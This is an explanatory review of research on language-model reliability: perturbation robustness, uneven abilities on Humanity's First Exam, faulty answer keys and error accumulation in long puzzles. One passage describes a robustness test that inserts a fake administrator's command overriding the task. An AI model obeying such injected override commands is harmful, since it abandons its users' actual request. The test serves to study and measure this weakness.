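The numerator is the within-task variance from the previous section, with wordings in place of attempts. $\Pi$ was about half for most open-weight models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. It needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that gets 96% of answers right and makes its few errors at random has a $\Pi$ of 1, while a model that always fails the same half of the questions has a $\Pi$ of 0.

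Most of these results come from models that answered with little or no reasoning. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from three word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. They didn't test GPT-5 at higher reasoning effort and regard its results as a lower bound.

Logic puzzles allow a cleaner test, because a program can verify that two versions are equivalent. A 2-SAT problem is a list of conditions with two options each, such as "either Ana is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team". The solver must decide whether all the conditions can hold at once and, if so, give an assignment that satisfies them. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) used these problems to test seven open models and examined four of them more closely.

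Accuracy was similar whether the conditions were about teams, locked doors or letters, as long as each condition followed a fixed sentence pattern. Shuffling the conditions lowered accuracy in every family of problems tested except one, where accuracy rose. The models also rarely detected repetition. A list of 50 conditions followed by a copy with the names changed was about as hard as 100 different conditions.

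Accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote the conditions as short detective, spy or heist stories. Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra text, which makes the conditions harder to extract. Mistakes in the stories may also account for part of the drop. A second model checked every paragraph, but if it missed an error in 1 of every 200 paragraphs, a puzzle with 50 conditions would have a 22% chance of containing at least one wrong condition.

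Golsefid's August 2026 study measures how much a problem can be changed before a model's accuracy drops sharply. It applies seven kinds of change to the GSM-Symbolic problems at five levels of severity, for a total of 4,473 tests. A model's "collapse point" is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the original problems. Neither o4-mini nor Gemini 2.5 Flash collapsed at any level of paraphrase, typos, reformatting, irrelevant sentences or padding. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences, and the small Phi4-mini collapsed at the second level of typos.

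All four models' accuracy collapsed in the two remaining categories, conflicting instructions and unanswerable questions. Both test more than wording. At the highest level of conflict, the prompt contains a fake administrator's command to override the task, so a model marked wrong on the sum may be following that command. For the unanswerable questions, the right response is an objection instead of a number. The three larger models objected to impossible premises only 7% to 8% of the time, but the prompt had told them to return a final number. The unanswerable questions are also the main reason o4-mini's overall accuracy fell from 98% to 65% at the highest level.

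### From lower accuracy to pattern matching

Researchers often infer from results like these that a model was matching familiar patterns instead of reasoning. That inference is sound only if the wording was all that changed and the score measured only reasoning. Ciphers and contradictory commands change more than the wording, because they make the task harder or ambiguous. Scores also reflect more than reasoning when a model refuses to answer, as Claude did, or doesn't finish. Phi4-reasoning-plus, one of the models Es-sebbani and colleagues tested, scored 95% on contradictory puzzles with five conditions and 0% on those with 50, but it often ran out of space before giving an answer.

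The Alice results are the strongest evidence for pattern matching. The question is short, the arithmetic is trivial, and the main prompts did not limit the answer's length. The control questions rule out several simpler explanations. Training on one version of the question also failed to help with a closely related one, which would be expected if the model had learned a template.

A model that fails on some versions of a problem may still have a sound method. Nezhurina and colleagues found that when GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered correctly, their reasoning was often correct too. In their view, the models could reason properly but not reliably. This seems more plausible than the claim that the models never reasoned, because a model without any valid method would be unlikely to produce valid arguments with some numbers in the problem and not with others.

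Stable accuracy doesn't prove sound reasoning either, as the Llama model trained on the Alice problem shows. Štefánik and colleagues have therefore set up a contest in which entrants use a model's internal workings to predict whether it will still answer correctly when a problem is changed. Their better baseline, which uses the model's internal signs of confidence, was right 69% of the time on one small model, compared with 50% for guessing. That is not accurate enough to establish whether any particular answer came from sound reasoning.

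### What a fair test must control

In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four models to count the items in a list and varied only the kind of item: addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. The gap between a model's best and worst kinds of item was 41 points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. They then tested rival explanations one at a time by equalising the number of tokens, telling the models which symbol separated the items, and putting tags around each item. The gaps for o3 and Claude persisted in every case.

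The smaller gaps may be due to chance. The scores are multiples of 1/80, which suggests 80 lists of each kind. If a model had a 50% chance of counting any list correctly, its best and worst scores across the six kinds would still differ by about 14 points on average.

A fair perturbation test needs at least the following:

- Repeated attempts at both versions, including a fresh run of the original. Štefánik and colleagues leave out problems that a model doesn't solve reliably to begin with, which is sensible, but one success isn't enough to qualify. If a model solves every problem 70% of the time and the tester keeps only those it solved on its first attempt, the score will fall from 100% to 70% on the next attempt even with identical wording.
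- A check that the meaning and the answer are still correct, by a program where possible. Of the 5,673 changed problems that Golsefid generated, 21% failed at least one automatic check.
- Separate counts of wrong answers, refusals and unfinished answers, with enough room for the model to finish.
- A measurement of any added work on its own. For an encoded problem, this means asking the model only to restore the text. For an irrelevant clause, it means comparing it with neutral text of the same length.
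- A list of perturbations fixed in advance, with the average loss reported as well as the worst.
- Some unpublished problems, so that a model can't do well on the originals from memory and then appear brittle when the wording changes.

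## Hard problems solved and easy ones missed

Repeating or rewording a single task can reveal inconsistency or brittleness. Uneven ability means that the tasks that are hard for a model are not the ones that are hard for people, so detecting it requires comparing different tasks. For example, a model might prove a hard theorem on every attempt and in every wording, but also miscount the mugs in a photograph every time.

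One way to put a number on the mismatch is to compare tasks in pairs. Suppose a share $h_i$ of people succeed at task *i*, and a model succeeds with probability $p_i$. A pair of tasks is inverted if people do better on one and the model does better on the other:

$$h_i>h_j \quad\text{but}\quad p_i<p_j$$

Leaving ties aside, the share of inverted pairs is 0 if the model and people have the same order of difficulty, 1 if the orders are exactly opposite, and about half if they are unrelated. These figures are invented:

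| Task | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Count the mugs in a photograph | 98% | 70% |
| Split a restaurant bill | 95% | 99% |
| Find the flaw in a short argument | 60% | 95% |
| Prove an olympiad inequality | 1% | 85% |

Three of the six pairs are inverted, and all three include the mugs. The result depends on who the people are and which tasks the tester picks, so no model has a single true degree of unevenness. A pocket calculator would also score badly, but nobody expects it to count mugs. Unevenness causes trouble in language models because people who have watched one prove a theorem reasonably assume that it can count.

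Unlike most benchmarks, ReliabilityBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, has data on how hard people find each question. It has 401 questions without images, on subjects such as simple arithmetic, geography and science, and 189 residents of the United States and Britain took it, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). Zhou and colleagues found that models generally did better on the questions people considered easier, but still made mistakes at every level of difficulty, including the easiest.

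### The jagged frontier

The usual name for this pattern comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

One set of 18 tasks involved inventing and marketing a new shoe. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. In another task, consultants had to make a recommendation to a company based on a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong answer, and the notes showed why. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4.

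Dell'Acqua and colleagues built the second task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Skilled consultants who used GPT-4 without knowing this did worse than those who worked without it. Because the task was designed this way, the experiment couldn't show where the limits of GPT-4's ability lay or how often a consultant would run into them. The numbers are also out of date, since they describe a model from early 2023.

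Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the idea its other common name, "jagged intelligence", in a July 2024 post. His examples included models that could solve complex mathematics problems but wrongly gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9, or played tic-tac-toe badly. He argued that a model's abilities do not improve together the way a person's tend to while growing up. According to The Decoder's *frontier models fail hard at humanitys last exam*, he has also compared the pattern to Moravec's paradox, the older observation from robotics that formal reasoning is easier for machines than the seeing and moving that any small child can do.

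### Humanity's First Exam

Examples like Karpathy's are easy to collect and hard to interpret, because people share the failures and not the thousands of correct answers. Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from such posts and tried to turn them into a measurement. They collected widely shared failures from X and Reddit, expanded them into a trial set of 500 prompts, and sorted those into 23 narrow skills. Then they wrote new "seed" prompts for each skill, which had to meet these conditions:

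- The prompt tests one skill, so that a failure points to a specific weakness.
- At least one of five models fails it at least once in four attempts. The five were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, and the screening took place in May and June 2026.
- Reviewers agree that the task is simple to explain, that people can do it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. Kelly and colleagues call this last quality "shock value".

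This produced 321 seeds. The finished benchmark has 136 families covering 20 of the skills. Each family has a seed and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic, making 544 prompts in total. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

At least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Eighteen models then attempted every prompt six times, without web search or code.

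The main score, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. If the model succeeds at prompt *j* of a family with probability $p_j$, the family contributes

$$\text{family pass}^4=\prod_{j=1}^{4}p_j^{\,4}$$

and the score is the average over the 136 families. Family pass@4 is the lenient counterpart. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once, which would make it

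$$\text{family pass@}4=1-\prod_{j=1}^{4}(1-p_j)^4$$

The results fit this description better than a stricter version in which a model has to solve each of the four prompts at least once. The weakest model had a family pass^4 of 18.6%, so there were probably a fair number of prompts it never solved, yet its family pass@4 was at least 98.5%.

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score, 92.4%. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, was fifth with 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1 points.

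The benchmark has 136 families, so its scores have wide margins of error. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the confidence intervals come from redrawing the families at random 10,000 times and measuring how much the score changes. The standard formula for a proportion gives a 95% margin of at most about 4.5 points either way for Astra and 6.7 for Carbon. Astra's lead over Carbon is too large to be due to chance, but Carbon's lead over Fable could be.

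### Where the failures are

If a model had a 98% chance of answering any prompt correctly and its errors were independent, it would get 16 out of 16 on

$$0.98^{16}\approx 0.72$$

of the families. At 96%, the figure would be 52%. (Independent errors would give 85% to 92% only if the model answered each prompt once.) The top five averaged 85.8%, well above what independent errors would produce. Their failures must therefore cluster in particular prompts or families, leaving most families with no failures at all.

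Astra's pass@1 was 97.8%, or about 72 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts. Suppose the benchmark estimates family pass^4 from the six attempts with the unbiased formula of Yao and colleagues, whose work it builds on. A family with a single wrong answer then loses two-thirds of its credit, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four attempts out of six avoid the wrong one. Astra lost the equivalent of 10.3 families, so between 11 and 15 families contained a wrong answer. Astra was wrong at least a fifth of the time in those families and never in the other 121 or more.

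Astra's scores could mean that it lacks an ability or that it has the ability but can't use it dependably. A model that lacked the ability might fail the same 12 prompts on every attempt and no others. Its pass@1 would be 97.8%, and its family pass^4 would be 92.6% if the 12 prompts fell in 10 families, almost exactly Astra's scores. A model that couldn't use the ability dependably might fail 24 prompts half the time, and it would get almost the same scores if those prompts also fell in 10 families.

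Kelly and colleagues present the gap as a shortfall in reliability hidden behind nearly complete capability. But a family pass@4 of 100% is weaker evidence of capability than it sounds. If only one success in a family is required, a model can get full credit for solving one prompt even if it never solves the other three. The strict score can understate capability, because inconsistency and brittleness lower it as well as lack of ability. Publishing the number of successes for each prompt would separate these causes.

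People's scores also complicate the idea that the models fail at things people find easy. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, and the best models averaged 96% to 98%. The comparison is rough because the raters' figure is for the seeds, and it favors the raters because any seed that two of them got wrong was left out of the final set. Still, a leading model is probably more accurate on these questions than a person working through them once. If so, the model is still uneven in the kind of mistake it makes. It may give the same wrong count of mugs several times in a row, whereas a person who miscounts usually notices on a second look.

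### Vision and reasoning effort

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. This is partly because 316 of the 544 prompts contain an image, but the models must also have been wrong about twice as often on those prompts as on text-only ones.

More reasoning helps much less with visual tasks than with mathematical and algorithmic ones, which include following formatting rules and manipulating symbols. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort, scores rose by 42.4 points on the mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 points on the visual ones, even though the visual tasks accounted for most of the failures and so had room for improvement. A likely explanation is that a model can check a sum by redoing it, but if it has mistaken five mugs for four, further reasoning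 will only carry the error forward.

Results were similar on a second benchmark with harder pictures. Humanity's Sixth Sense, from Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian, has 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who in a room has the unspoken authority. People scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and the median was 30.9%, according to the Russian-language article *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). Longer reasoning didn't help and sometimes made the answers worse, and cropping the images to the relevant part made little difference.

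Scale Labs attributed 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to vision and 5% to logic, but the two are probably harder to separate than those figures suggest. To identify who is in charge of a room, for example, a model has to detect where people are looking and interpret their glances, and a wrong answer seldom shows which step failed.

Visual weaknesses can also shrink quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, deliberately misassembled three pieces of IKEA furniture, photographed them, and asked models to find the mistake using the official instructions. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) to 80% in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺* (2026). The models could enlarge the photographs and run code, which Humanity's First Exam doesn't allow, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

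In the furniture test, IKEA's rating of how complicated each item is had no clear relation to how hard it was for the models. The camera angle, how well hidden the mistake was, and how much the testers had built on top of it all mattered more. The test covered only three items, so this result is only suggestive.

### How much the exam can show

The benchmark doesn't measure how often models fail at elementary questions in general, because its seeds are questions that a model had already failed. Suppose that only one elementary question in ten would pass the screening, and that Astra never fails the other nine. Its error rate would then be 2.2% on the benchmark but only 0.2% on elementary questions overall. The screening wasn't very strict, though. Five models attempted each candidate four times, and one failure in those 20 attempts was enough to include it, so a prompt that all five models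 solved 97% of the time still had a 46% chance of getting in. Some seeds are there because of one unlucky attempt, and newer models would do better on those even without any real improvement.

That qualifies what Google describes as significant progress on the benchmark over six months. The planned updates, however, will make later progress easy to underestimate. Google is running a public contest until December 15 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and plans to use them to keep the benchmark up to date. A test that continually replaces solved questions with unsolved ones will always show weaknesses, however rare they become in ordinary use.

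The choice of screening models may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. If new models share some weaknesses with earlier models from the same company, the benchmark contains more questions that target weaknesses in Gemini and Claude than in GPT. This could explain part of OpenAI's lead, though nobody has tested it. Repeating the screening with equal numbers of models from each company, or ranking the models only on seeds that GPT-5.5 failed, would give some idea of the effect.

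Google built the benchmark, holds the private questions and competes on it, which is a conflict of interest. The results don't look rigged in its favour, since OpenAI's models took the first two places. A Gemini model also graded the answers. Most answers are a number or a short list, so grading them takes little judgment, but the strict score is very sensitive to random grading errors. If the grader rejected one correct answer in 200, a perfect model would lose 7.7% of its families, slightly more than Astra lost in total. Astra's errors were too concentrated for random grading mistakes to explain most of them. It is harder to rule out that the grader consistently misread a particular kind of answer.

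The exam is also narrow by design. Every task is a single question with a short, checkable answer, so the exam doesn't test whether a model understands what its user wants. thezvi, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user asked for. This is one commentator's impression, partly based on other users' reactions. If it is right, the model with the best record on elementary questions has a weakness that the exam can't detect.

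### Wrong answer keys

At error rates of 2% or 3%, the accuracy of the answer key matters as much as the accuracy of the model. If 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have wrong answers in the key, a perfect model scores 98%, and a model that makes ten real mistakes scores about 97%. To anyone who trusts the key, the perfect model appears to have failed 20 questions. Readers who know the key is faulty may dismiss the second model's 3% error rate as noise and overlook ten elementary questions that it got wrong.

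Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, argue that this second mistake had become common. Once models scored in the high nineties on simple tests, researchers considered the tests finished and moved on to harder ones. Vendrow and colleagues ran leading models on 15 popular benchmarks and inspected by hand the questions that any model got wrong. They corrected faulty answer keys and removed ambiguous questions. They called the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a dependable model should score 100%.

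Many of the apparent failures disappeared once the faulty questions were gone, but the leading models of early 2025 still made real mistakes, including on word problems for primary-school children. Some of these mistakes followed a pattern. For example, when asked which of two events happened second, several models tended to name the one that happened first. In the original benchmarks, such errors were mixed in with faulty questions, so nobody had reason to look at them closely.

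The cleaning method misses errors in the answer key when every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, because no model appears to fail and nobody inspects the question. This is most likely when the models have learned the published answers from their training data, and it would make them look more dependable than they are.

Repeating the questions doesn't reveal a wrong answer key either. If the key is wrong, a model that always answers correctly will be marked wrong every time and seem to lack the ability. An ambiguous question can instead make a model look inconsistent, as some of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks did. Harder benchmarks are more likely to have wrong keys because fewer people can check them. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of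 expert knowledge, could be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the test's makers partly confirmed this.

Humanity's First Exam should have far fewer wrong answer keys, since its questions are easy and people checked the seeds. If a prompt's key is wrong, a correct answer fails on all six attempts, so Astra's score implies that at most 12 of the 544 prompts have wrong keys, unless Astra gave the same wrong answer as the key. Even five wrong keys, each in a different family, would account for nearly half of the families that Astra lost. Outside researchers can check the 112 prompts that Google has published, but only Google can check the other 432.

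## Errors in long chains of reasoning

A model that answers 98% of easy questions correctly will still fail most jobs that string 100 of them together. If one wrong answer spoils the job, the model gets through it only 13% of the time. The simplest model of such work assumes that each step succeeds with probability *p* and that nothing repairs an error. All *n* steps then succeed with probability

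$$p^n$$

At 99% a step, half of all runs have failed by step 69. At 99.9%, that takes until step 693. In general, the success rate drops to *s* after

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. When *p* is close to 1, this length is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, so a tenth as many errors allows ten times as many steps. On a test of single steps, the same improvement is a rise from 99% to 99.9%, which looks as if progress has almost stopped. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue on this basis that short benchmarks understate how much models are improving. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, had used similar assumptions in 2023 to argue the opposite, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

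Both arguments depend on what counts as a step. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) calculates that if each token had a 99.99% chance of being right, a 10,000-token answer would have only a 37% chance of being perfect. He doesn't accept this as a limit on models, because the calculation assumes they can't correct their errors. Many wrong tokens, such as a clumsy word in a proof, also do no harm.

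The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This assumption fails when some jobs are easier than others. Suppose every step succeeds in half of all jobs, and each step has a 98% chance of success in the other half. The average success rate per step is 99%, which the formula turns into a 0.1% chance that a job is still on course at step 693, but half of the jobs still are. The same problem affects time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. The chance of success can also change within a job, as the text gets longer or errors accumulate.

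The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. If a model is 99% accurate per step, detecting and fixing nine out of ten errors raises that to 99.9%. But models don't always detect their errors. In a case study from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B wrote 22 correct moves of a puzzle that needs 127, made an illegal move, wrote another 40 moves, and then stated that the puzzle was solved.

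### Testing execution alone

A model can fail a long task because it has a bad plan, lacks some knowledge, or makes mistakes while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that supplies the plan and the knowledge, so only execution mistakes should cause failures. The knowledge is a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. The plan is given as one word per turn, and the model looks up that word's number and adds it to a running total.

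The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of various sizes, without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its average step accuracy was therefore at most 95.5%, so its later steps must have been less accurate than its first. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers, but they had difficulty keeping a running total while also looking numbers up.

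Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically make later steps wrong. Step accuracy still fell, possibly because the conversation grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

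The length of the history and the errors in it both affected accuracy. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed almost perfect. But when the history contained more errors, even the largest models made more errors of their own. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, which after many mistakes is to make another.

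Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. A simpler possibility is that they never consulted the earlier answers, since their written reasoning didn't refer to them. In that case, the result might not apply to tasks in which a model has to build on its previous work. Telling models to recheck their totals didn't reliably fix the problem. It helped the Gemma models at first but used up their context sooner, and the Qwen reasoning models often made mistakes while rechecking.

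There is some evidence of self-conditioning outside the laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that a similar process occurred in about 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% on simulated household chores. These estimates are rough and include agents that kept repeating an unsuccessful action, which might happen without self-conditioning if the agent can't find an alternative.

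Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. The last column of the table below gives the error rate that the $p^n$ formula implies for reasoning models.

| Model | Additions at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
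| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 lasted 18 times as long as Gemini, though their implied accuracies per step are close, at 99.99% and 99.81%. These rates are only rough estimates, because a model can add a list in any order and check parts of it. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and got similar results.

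### Apple's puzzles and the reported collapse

The adding task was partly a response to a paper from Apple that had started a public argument three months earlier. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves.
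- Checker Jumping: swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line with one empty space, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves.
- River Crossing: take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, models without reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones.

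Shojaee and colleagues infer that the models lack a general ability to solve problems, and cite several further results as support. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning instead of more, even though most of their token allowance was unused. Putting a solution method in the prompt didn't help. Claude could solve the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but not an 11-move River Crossing, which suggests that it depended on having seen similar puzzles in training.

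A sudden collapse doesn't by itself show that reasoning has broken down. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate makes accuracy fall steeply. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine. If each of the 255 moves for eight disks has the same chance of success, 18.2% implies an accuracy of 99.3% per move, and the formula then predicts the following:

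| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

At a 3% success rate, two dozen attempts would produce no successes nearly half the time. Accuracy probably fell somewhat more steeply than a constant error rate would predict, since Shojaee and colleagues report accuracies above 50% at around 100 moves. A constant rate also doesn't explain why Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve, or why the models wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles.

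To test whether random sampling caused the errors, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but accumulating errors could still explain the collapse, because the model's most probable token can also be wrong.

### The replies

Lawsen wrote the best-known reply with Anthropic's Claude Opus, which he credits with most of the writing. One of his objections is that the models ran out of tokens or cut their answers short. He quotes a model that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for a final answer with up to 12 disks, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed the larger sizes.

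But the collapse came much earlier. The 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance. Lawsen acknowledges the gap and suggests that the models misjudge how much room they have. That could explain some incomplete lists and perhaps the shorter reasoning, but not wrong moves near the start of a list. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50.

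Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is stronger. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models received a zero on cases that no model could have solved. The revised version of the Apple paper drops these cases. Shojaee and colleagues respond that most of their models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves. The error therefore invalidated the results for six or more pairs but doesn't explain the earlier failures.

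Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy", but gives no numbers and says he couldn't afford enough trials for a proper sample. Even if the result is right, its relevance depends on what the puzzle is meant to test. A correct program shows that the model can specify the method, but the computer then carries out the 32,767 moves, which is the part the models got wrong. Shojaee and colleagues reject programs as a test for this reason, and because solutions to such a famous puzzle are probably in the training data.

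The models probably already knew the method for Tower of Hanoi, so it isn't surprising that putting it in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues point to Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, where a supplied method didn't help either. But that method is a search, which tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so this is weak evidence that models can't carry out given steps. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better design, with the optimal strategy for both puzzles in the prompt. The model also has to write down the position after every move, so researchers can distinguish a badly chosen move from a correct one recorded wrongly.

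The disagreement is partly about whether "reasoning" includes carrying out a known procedure without mistakes. Sinha and colleagues treat execution as a separate skill, while Shojaee and colleagues regard following logical steps as part of reasoning. The distinction matters to users mainly when no program can do the work. A model with a code tool can write a program to make a thousand disk moves, but it can't do the same for a thousand judgements about whether a contract clause is risky.

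### Later tests of the puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. To shorten the answers to Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position the model had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the only obstacle. Errors could still accumulate across requests, because the model had to get all 255 moves needed for eight disks right. Resuming the puzzle partway through may also be harder than continuing a pattern.

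Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. The $p^n$ formula doesn't describe this failure to make progress.

Gemini did far better on River Crossing than the Apple results would suggest. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs, which take as many as 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that most of the earlier models had failed. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the size of the puzzle matters less than the number of routes to a solution. The failure at 11 moves was evidently a weakness of particular models, not a limit on reasoning models in general.

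The strongest evidence for accumulating errors is in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), which uses a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks and asks only for the first *c* moves. This varies the length of the answer while keeping the size of the puzzle fixed. The disk labels are shuffled so that a model can't simply rely on a memorized solution. Accuracy collapsed as *c* increased, and a formula for small random errors that build up fitted the curve well. The fit shows that such errors could explain the collapse without a sudden loss of reasoning ability, though it doesn't exclude other causes.

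Newer models have not eliminated the problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, and again describes a sharp collapse on Tower of Hanoi when the solution gets too long. Both models were out of date by autumn 2026, and there seem to be no published scores on these puzzles for their flagship successors. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it can reliably make long sequences of moves. But in those games the model sees the new position after each move, whereas in Apple's puzzles it has to keep track of the position itself.

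### Several problems in one context

A model's earlier work may also interfere with a later problem that doesn't depend on it. Golikov and colleagues tested this in their Robust Reasoning Benchmark, using the ordinary text of AIME 2024 problems. They put several unrelated problems in one prompt, asked the model to solve them all, and scored only the last. If the earlier problems don't interfere, the model should do as well on the last problem as when it gets that problem alone.

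GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed little or no decline, but Claude Opus 4.6 and all five open-weight models did worse on the last problem in a series. The open-weight models ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, so greater size didn't prevent the decline. Because of the cost, the commercial models were tested with only one longer series, of four problems, so GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro might still decline over a series of more than four.

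Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline to "attention dilution". When a language model computes a new token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it draws on that token. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on an old problem leaves less for the current one. The researchers infer this dilution from the drop in accuracy. They conclude that standard attention has a fundamental flaw and that models need a way to clear their working notes between tasks.

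The experiment shows that earlier problems can lower accuracy on a later one, but not why. A drop in accuracy doesn't show where the model's attention went, and measuring attention weights wouldn't identify the cause either, since a model can put weight on a token that hardly changes its answer. A better test would be to block attention to the earlier problems while the model works on the last one, changing nothing else, and see whether accuracy recovers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini are also evidence against a fundamental flaw in standard attention, unless their undisclosed designs use something else.

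Other explanations are possible. A model might write less reasoning for the last problem because it has already written so much, or mistakes on the earlier problems might make further mistakes more likely, as in the adding task. Cut-off answers can't explain the decline, because Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached the token limit (65,536 to 128,000 tokens for the open models) as correct in this test. If anything, this scoring made the decline look smaller.

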